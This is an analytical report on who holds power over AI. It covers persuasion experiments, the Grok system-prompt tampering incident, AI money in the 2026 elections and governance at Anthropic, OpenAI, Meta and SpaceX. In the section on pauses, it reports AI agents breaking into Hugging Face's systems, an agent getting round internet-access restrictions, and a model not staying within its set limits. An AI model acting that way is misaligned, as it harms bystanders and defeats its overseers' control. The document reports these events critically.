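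The settlement of the Fable 5 dispute had some of these features. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes a post that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the controls ended, saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model and to strengthen America's leadership in AI. A regulator who also wants the company to win may be slow to find fault with it. By choosing who could try GPT-5.6 Sol first, the administration also gained a way to reward its friends, whether or not it used it. Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. The government then showed that it already had most of this power, although no such protection was in place.

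Courts can keep companies and the state separate only if someone sues. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's label, which it had little hope of removing through negotiation. It had good reason to settle the dispute over Fable 5, because it wanted the model back and had a share sale to prepare. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the Commerce Department on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

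## Can owners of AI steer opinion and elections?

Voters choose the legislators who write the laws that companies must obey, so an owner who could change how people vote would also gain influence over the government. The owner of an AI company could seek political influence by changing the answers users get from the company's models, or by spending money on campaigns and lobbying. Changing the answers would be a case of Lukes's third form of power, shaping what people want.

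### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

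The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and most groups had time to prepare. Some persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and others had come through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals themselves.

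| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. They matched the AI's persuasiveness only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making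 things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations. Someone who uses an assistant every day might have hundreds of conversations with it before an election, but the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss policy.

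Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the owner of a persuasive model might gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if every campaign could use it. Suppose two campaigns in a local referendum on a data centre pay for the same model, and it writes strong messages for one side and weak ones for the other. The owner has then favoured one campaign even though both have equal access.

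### Assistants with a hidden slant

An owner who wanted to influence people quietly would probably use something subtler than an assistant that argues with them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) built and tested a writing tool that suggested politically slanted continuations as people typed short essays.

In the first of their two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose tool made suggestions favouring the tests were nearly half a point closer to that view afterwards, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards favouring the tests. The tool also had more effect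 than a plain list of the same arguments. Half a point is about an eighth of the scale's range, close to the immediate effect in Hackenburg's experiments, although the questions were different.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who used the AI tool again moved towards its slant, while the views of those who wrote without it did not. Telling people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded as much as the one in Hackenburg's study did.

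Slanted answers also seem to influence people in ordinary question-and-answer use. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans divide a city budget with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. On average, Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. The model is old and the sample is small, but the experiment is closer than a debate to how people use an assistant.

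A reputation for bias can reduce an assistant's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of a common economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Some first read that the model was biased against their own party, next to a picture of Altman with one of the other party's leaders. The model persuaded this group 28 per cent less than it did people who had read nothing. The warning made people argue back more, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that warning people before a conversation gives them some protection.

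These results are hard to reconcile with the failed warnings in the writing experiment. People may resist an opponent's arguments more easily than a sentence they have half written themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also appealed to party loyalty, which a general notice about bias does not. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite their warning, and an owner known for supporting one party might keep nearly all of his influence over that party's voters.

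### Grok and the instruction of 14 May

At least one deployed assistant has changed its political answers because of an instruction from inside the company that runs it. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers.

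xAI admitted that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The company said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated its policies. It also conceded that whoever did it had got round its review of such changes (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)). xAI called the change unauthorised but, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted, did not say what had happened to the staff involved. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

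Many observers suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and had accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". This gives him a possible motive, but it is not evidence that he ordered the change. SpaceDaily quotes a reply to a user in which Grok's output stated that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Such output is weak evidence of a model's actual instructions, because models often produce plausible but false explanations. xAI did confirm that there was an instruction, but not that anyone in charge had approved it.

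The case shows that one person with the right access could change what a widely used assistant told people about politics without retraining the model. The attempt was clumsy, and people noticed within hours because the answers turned up under questions about baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the assistant round the clock. Publication makes it harder to hide this sort of instruction. But an owner can also slant a model through training, by rewarding the answers he prefers, and a published prompt would not reveal that.

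### From a slanted answer to a vote

These experiments cannot show whether a slant would go unnoticed in a product with millions of users, because each participant saw only one set of suggestions or answers. Journalists and researchers can put the same question to a real assistant thousands of times and compare its answers with its rivals' answers. This would probably expose a slant that every user receives, but it would be much less likely to expose one that appeared only when the user seemed undecided and lived in a closely contested state.

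The participants also had no second assistant to consult. In ordinary life people can ask another company's model or a friend, and if the leading assistants leaned in different directions, their effects would partly cancel out. But people who think an answer is balanced have no reason to check it, which weakens this protection. It would disappear if all the leading assistants leaned the same way, which could happen without any agreement if their developers hired similar people or feared the same politicians.

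Opinions about a policy are also much easier to change than votes. Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that changing the outcome of an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That is roughly how many of Donald Trump's voters would have had to switch for him to lose the state in 2016, when he won it by about 44,000 votes, although he would still have become president. In 2024 he won it by about 120,000, so about 60,000 would have had to switch.

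Suppose a tenth of the state's seven million voters had relied on one assistant for political information, and half of those 700,000 supported Trump. The assistant would have had to change the votes of about one in six of those 350,000 supporters. The experiments provide no evidence that a slant could do this in a presidential race, where most people have made up their minds. It is more plausible in a local contest or a referendum, where many voters know little about the choice and might ask an assistant to explain it.

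### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light rules set by Congress instead of the states. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, whereas Leading the Future's money came mainly from individuals.

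NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for what the two networks spent and how their candidates did, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
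| Spending in New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Bores, a member of the state assembly, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to disclose more about safety. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan, and he was the only candidate anywhere that Leading the Future opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, even though one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded that company. The funders presumably thought voters would care more about Palantir than about AI rules, or might even like the rules.

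*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported shortly before the vote that groups partly funded by Anthropic had since spent more than $10 million supporting Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had promised another $3.5 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts the total from AI groups on both sides at more than $27 million.

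Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39. Leading the Future wanted this result, but it is hard to say that the group caused it. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's side also spent far more of the AI money than his opponents did, and some observers thought the attacks had helped him by making him better known. The advertisements decided the race only if, after counting any voters won back by the money for Bores, they moved at least 2 per cent of voters from him to Lasher. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

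The November results were bad for the largest donors. Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of this supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Musk's fortune comes mostly from cars and rockets, so his spending is better evidence of what very rich people can do than of what AI wealth funds. Two groups linked to Leading the Future's donors spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

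Leading the Future's 41 winners don't contradict this, because many of them were in safe seats. A donor who backs only favourites will see most of them win even if the money changes nothing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a WIRED report that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Public First had a lower success rate, but its winners included Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written state AI laws in Colorado and California.

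The networks seem to have decided that the public didn't want to hear from them. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In September, Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

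### How little the money moves, and what it may prevent

Winning candidates usually spend more than losing ones, partly because donors prefer to give to likely winners. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) controlled for this by comparing American House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so their personal qualities stayed roughly constant while their budgets changed. He found that an extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

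Later experiments have mostly produced similar results. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people and found only small average effects on how they intended to vote, regardless of who paid for the advertisements or who saw them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election.

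Kalla and Broockman's result applies to contests in which voters can learn most of what they want to know from party labels. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown, so advertising can matter more. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites a TechCrunch report that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The research therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI money could decide who controls Congress, but less reason to dismiss its effect in a district like Bores's.

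Another reply is that the money is aimed at legislators more than at voters. Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Leading the Future borrowed its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. After Brown lost, other politicians had a reason to avoid offending the industry, whether or not the spending caused his defeat.

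Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring an AI bill gives her a one-in-five chance of facing an $8 million campaign, and that such a campaign would cut her chance of re-election from 90 to 80 per cent. On average, sponsoring the bill lowers her chance of re-election by two percentage points. If she cares about another bill almost as much, she may sponsor that one instead. The network then saves its money, no voter sees an advertisement, and studies of how advertising changes votes will miss the effect. This is agenda-setting, the second form of power that Lukes described.

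The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. Some evidence points the other way. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million. Rutinel and Wiener are going to Congress. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. But politicians who had already made their names by regulating AI were the least likely to give way. A better test would compare what legislators in safe and vulnerable seats proposed before and after the money arrived.

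Public First also weakens the threat, since a legislator who angers one set of AI donors may now expect help from another. Friedman thought dissent was safer where rich patrons disagreed with one another, as they did here. But the two networks disagree about how to regulate the industry, not about whether it should grow, and NDTV Profit describes both as unabashed promoters of AI. A candidate who wanted to stop the construction of large data centres could have expected much less help from either. The Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, helped defeat two congressional candidates, but it spent only a little over $1 million against each.

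Lobbying depends even less on voters. American law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and on which issues, but not which officials their lobbyists met or what the lobbyists said. The totals measure effort rather than influence, and a small sum may achieve a lot when legislators know less about a model than the company that built it. If a lobbyist persuades a committee's staff to drop a clause from a draft bill, there may be no vote on the clause and no public record of why it was removed.

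## Who decides inside the companies?

People inside a company decide which clauses its lobbyists will fight, which models to release and which customers to cut off. If OpenAI or Anthropic has power over others, particular people there hold it, so it matters whether anyone can overrule them. Suppose a chief executive wants to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on. The hospitals are less dependent on his judgement if an independent board can stop him. But if he can replace the board, it protects them little better than his good intentions would, and Pettit argues that good intentions are not enough to end domination.

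### Owners who lost control and founders who kept it

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They concluded that managers who owned few of the shares controlled 44 per cent of these companies. The telephone company AT&T had hundreds of thousands of shareholders, none of whom owned as much as 1 per cent of it. Many strangers would have had to act together to replace the directors, so in practice the managers chose the people who were meant to supervise them.

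Managers who ran a company badly still risked losing their jobs. As the legal scholar Henry Manne pointed out in 1965, the company's share price would fall, and an outsider could buy the shares cheaply and dismiss the managers.

Founder shares reverse the process that Berle and Means described. AT&T's owners lost control because there were so many of them, whereas founders who give themselves extra votes can sell most of a company and still run it. Ownership and control are still separate, but now identifiable people have arranged the separation in advance, and no takeover can succeed without their consent.

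Mark Zuckerberg has over 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. He would win a vote even if every other shareholder opposed him. A proposal that loses with only 30 per cent of all the votes may still have won more than three-quarters of the votes he does not hold.

For years Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Zuckerberg never needed to persuade the other shareholders, though they might not have protected children any better, since many of them also profited from the advertising.

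### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic planned to list its shares in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of shares and is selling only one, Class A, to the public. Class A shares carry one vote each and together have 49.9 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

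Each founder who remains at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a shareholder vote, even if the other three and every outside investor disagree (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Selling more Class A shares will not dilute their control. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (L.A. Times, 2026).

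The founders will also each own about 3.2 per cent of the ordinary Class A shares after the sale, or about 22 per cent between them, according to Financial Express. If they all agree, they will control about 61 per cent of the votes, roughly as much as Zuckerberg has at Meta. The prospectus warns buyers that they cannot swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". But buyers' votes would matter if the founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, which could easily happen once an even number of founders remained. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Class F votes would then generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

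At Anthropic, a single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, so the founders do not choose the whole board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's purpose is to help directors balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions will have consequences far beyond the company.

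The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust will elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the shareholders, in practice the founders, will elect another three. The trust will nominate the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects only independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

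If the trustees decide that the chief executive is taking reckless risks, they cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They need the votes of four of the seven directors. They can replace their own three directors with people who will vote against him. If the founders' three support him, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can replace that director only if the committee agrees.

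Something similar had happened before the new structure took effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted in a forum comment. By early October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, according to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so the empty seat gave him the deciding vote.

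The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. Executives who wanted to loosen a safeguard would not need to ask them first. The trustees could object, but to do more they would have to replace directors.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Outsiders know less about how the trust can be removed than about how it votes, because the agreement that governs it is not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that a supermajority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

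Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably vote through Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders and carry votes on only a few matters. If he is right, the employees provide some protection, since they might well refuse, but they are inside the company and work for the founders.

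Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' special share lapses. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so replacing most of the elected directors would require winning at least two annual elections. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so control would pass from departing founders to a body that no shareholder, customer or voter had chosen.

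### Who can dismiss a chief executive

At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business since the company restructured in October 2025, and it can replace them at any time. On paper, this gives it much more power than the Anthropic trust has, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares when the restructuring took effect. But largely the same people sat on both boards at the time, so any decision to overrule the company's directors would have fallen mostly to those same directors.

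SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 in a listing that concentrated power in Musk's hands. It had earlier moved its legal home to Texas, where, Renta notes, companies can bar shareholders from suing insiders unless those shareholders own a very large number of shares.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses three and the founders three; the seventh needs the consent of both sides | Four of seven directors, so the trust cannot do it alone |
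| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the foundation by replacing the board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding over 60 per cent of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Shareholders, with voting power concentrated in Musk | The board, but hardly against Musk's wishes |

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies where the chief executive's colleagues could outvote him in a shareholder election, which makes Amodei less powerful in his company than Zuckerberg or Musk is in his. This check is weaker than seven independent people would provide, because two of the founders are siblings, and all seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. They also chose who would belong to Founder LLC. Wise notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but is not a member.

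### Five days at OpenAI

A legal power to dismiss someone can fail if the people who hold it depend on those who would have to accept the dismissal. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. OpenAI's founders had given the board no duty to increase profits so that it could put safety first.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and supplied its compute. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how venture capitalists also pressed the board to give way. Altman returned after five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

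The directors could remove Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had left, OpenAI would have kept its model weights and its name, but hardly anyone who could build the next model. Microsoft could have hired those people and given them the chips they were used to. Emerson's rule explains the result better than the company's charter does, because the board needed the staff and Microsoft more than they needed the board.

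The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since their shares were valuable and the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. That isn't enough to conclude that money defeated safety, because the directors gave the staff very little explanation, and many people who cared about safety may have thought the decision was a bad one. The crisis shows that a board is unlikely to win such a dispute if it can't persuade the people it relies on.

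That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's 2026 structure does make a repeat less likely, but mainly because it makes the chief executive harder to dismiss. If the trustees did dismiss the chief executive, they would face much the same threat of a staff walkout, perhaps led by the other founders.

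### What employees can refuse to do

OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring back their chief executive, but employees can also use it to limit what executives do. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees had changed what the company did for nearly seven years, but they had no way to enforce the promise once managers decided to drop it.

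Individuals who leave have less effect than a large group that threatens to leave. When Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was more to do, and Leike joined Anthropic. Outsiders learned something from his departure that they could not have learned otherwise, but OpenAI also lost an internal critic.

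In July 2026, employees addressed the speed of the whole field in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The letter may have helped make the subject respectable among executives, though a series of security failures that summer also gave them reasons to take it up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

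Competition between developers limits what staff at any one company can achieve. If 500 engineers at one developer persuaded it to slow down, its rivals would gain customers, and those engineers' shares would lose value. A letter signed by staff across several companies partly avoids this problem, because each signatory can hope that the other companies will slow down too. But managers have to worry about such a letter only if the signatories might later refuse to work.

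Selling shares to the public could weaken or strengthen employees' check on the company. Employees whose savings are in the company's stock have a reason to keep quiet about anything that might lower its price. But once they can sell that stock, they can also afford to resign. In either case, their leverage lasts only as long as the company needs them, so automated research could weaken it.

### Pauses that no outsider had to approve

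In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies stopped work they considered too risky. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. As it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

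In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

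These decisions slowed the companies down in a very competitive market, which is evidence against the view that executives never put safety before revenue. But the decisions also protected the companies, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits or an order like the one that switched off Fable 5. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, and they had to rely on the companies' own accounts of much of what had stopped.

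The executives who chose to pause also decided what counted as safe enough to restart. By contrast, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, the American aviation regulator grounded the model in March 2019. Boeing could not return it to service until the regulator agreed, twenty months later, even though the company's managers may have been convinced much earlier that they had fixed the fault. OpenAI decided for itself to restart its training run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, although an escaped agent could have harmed people who had never used its products.

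### Protection from investors and from everyone else

The best case for these structures is that they let a company give up profit for a good reason. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people their conduct affects. Its directors could refuse such an offer, and the founders' votes would prevent shareholders from replacing them for doing so.

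The New York Times Company is one respectable precedent. It also sells shares to the public while a family trust elects most of its directors, an arrangement meant to protect the newspaper's independence. Investors who would have preferred fewer foreign bureaus and higher dividends have had to accept this. Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable work.

But protecting managers from investors does not make them accountable to the public. In 1932, the law professor Merrick Dodd argued that managers should serve the community as well as shareholders. Berle, also a law professor, replied that it would be a mistake to release managers from their duty to shareholders before anyone had designed an enforceable duty to someone else. Otherwise, he thought, they would have more freedom to do as they liked.

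His objection applies rather well to public benefit corporations. Anthropic is one, incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to make directors balance the competing interests. In a listed company, those suing must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even then, a court will generally accept a decision made by well-informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. A patient harmed by a product might sue over the injury, but could not ask a court to enforce the company's public purpose.

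Anthropic's purpose is also very broad. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive, and doubted that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" would know how to measure that benefit. According to the L.A. Times column, Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and faced federal charges over users' privacy seven years later. Anthropic's purpose has more legal force than a motto, but directors who sincerely believed that faster development would benefit humanity could cite it to justify almost any release.

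The founders are also among Anthropic's largest individual shareholders, so they have their own interest in profit even when they are protected from other investors. On balance, the structure restrains outside investors much more reliably than the founders. That is an advantage if the founders have better judgement than the stock market, which is possible, but people outside the company who disagree have no way to act on their view. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* notes the tension between selling shares to the public and arguing for more concentrated control of the company.

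### People with neither shares nor a job there

None of the four companies lets its users or the public elect a director. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider the public's interests, and may do so conscientiously, but the public can neither choose nor remove them. A hospital that disagreed with the trustees about when to withdraw a model could write to them, but they would not have to reply.

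OpenAI comes closest to having an outside check, because a charity still controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California enforce charity law on the public's behalf, and they approved the company's 2025 restructuring only after negotiating conditions, including that the charity's safety committee could halt the release of a model. Voters in those two states have an indirect say because they elect their attorneys general, but people elsewhere have none. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

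Meta has experimented with letting users challenge its decisions through its Oversight Board, which has heard appeals since 2020 about posts that the company removed or left up. The board's members are mostly lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it can only make recommendations on wider policy. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board complained that the company had announced the change hastily. The board has no say over who runs Meta, and it cannot hear appeals from a business that has lost access to an AI model or a bystander whose computer an AI agent has broken into.

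## Who should hold the technology: a few firms, governments or everyone?

Users and bystanders have almost no say in who runs the AI companies. Some proposals would transfer the technology to other people, some would let others overrule its present owners, and some would make everyone less dependent on the owners. A transfer moves power without reducing it, as Hale said of handing a factory to officials, and people who can overrule an owner also gain some power. Only the proposals that make people less dependent reduce power over others.

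### The safety case for a few guarded firms

Some people think only a few firms should hold the most capable models, because criminals could misuse them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Criminals with such a model could attack banks or hospitals before anyone had fixed the flaws.

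When fewer organisations hold a dangerous model, thieves have fewer places to steal it from. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting the model leak, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4 per cent for 4 holders and 87 per cent for 200. Officials can also inspect 4 companies more closely than 200.

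Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it chose, starting with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model through Anthropic's own service or those of cloud companies without receiving the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off anyone who misused it.

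The White House objected to Anthropic's next expansion of access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that compute was "not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. In June, after several weeks of consulting the government and others, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic both wrote and applied it, and neither announcement mentions an appeal for organisations it turned down.

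According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the US government decided who could have the successor model, Mythos 5, after the export order of June 2026. The first recipients were reportedly about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

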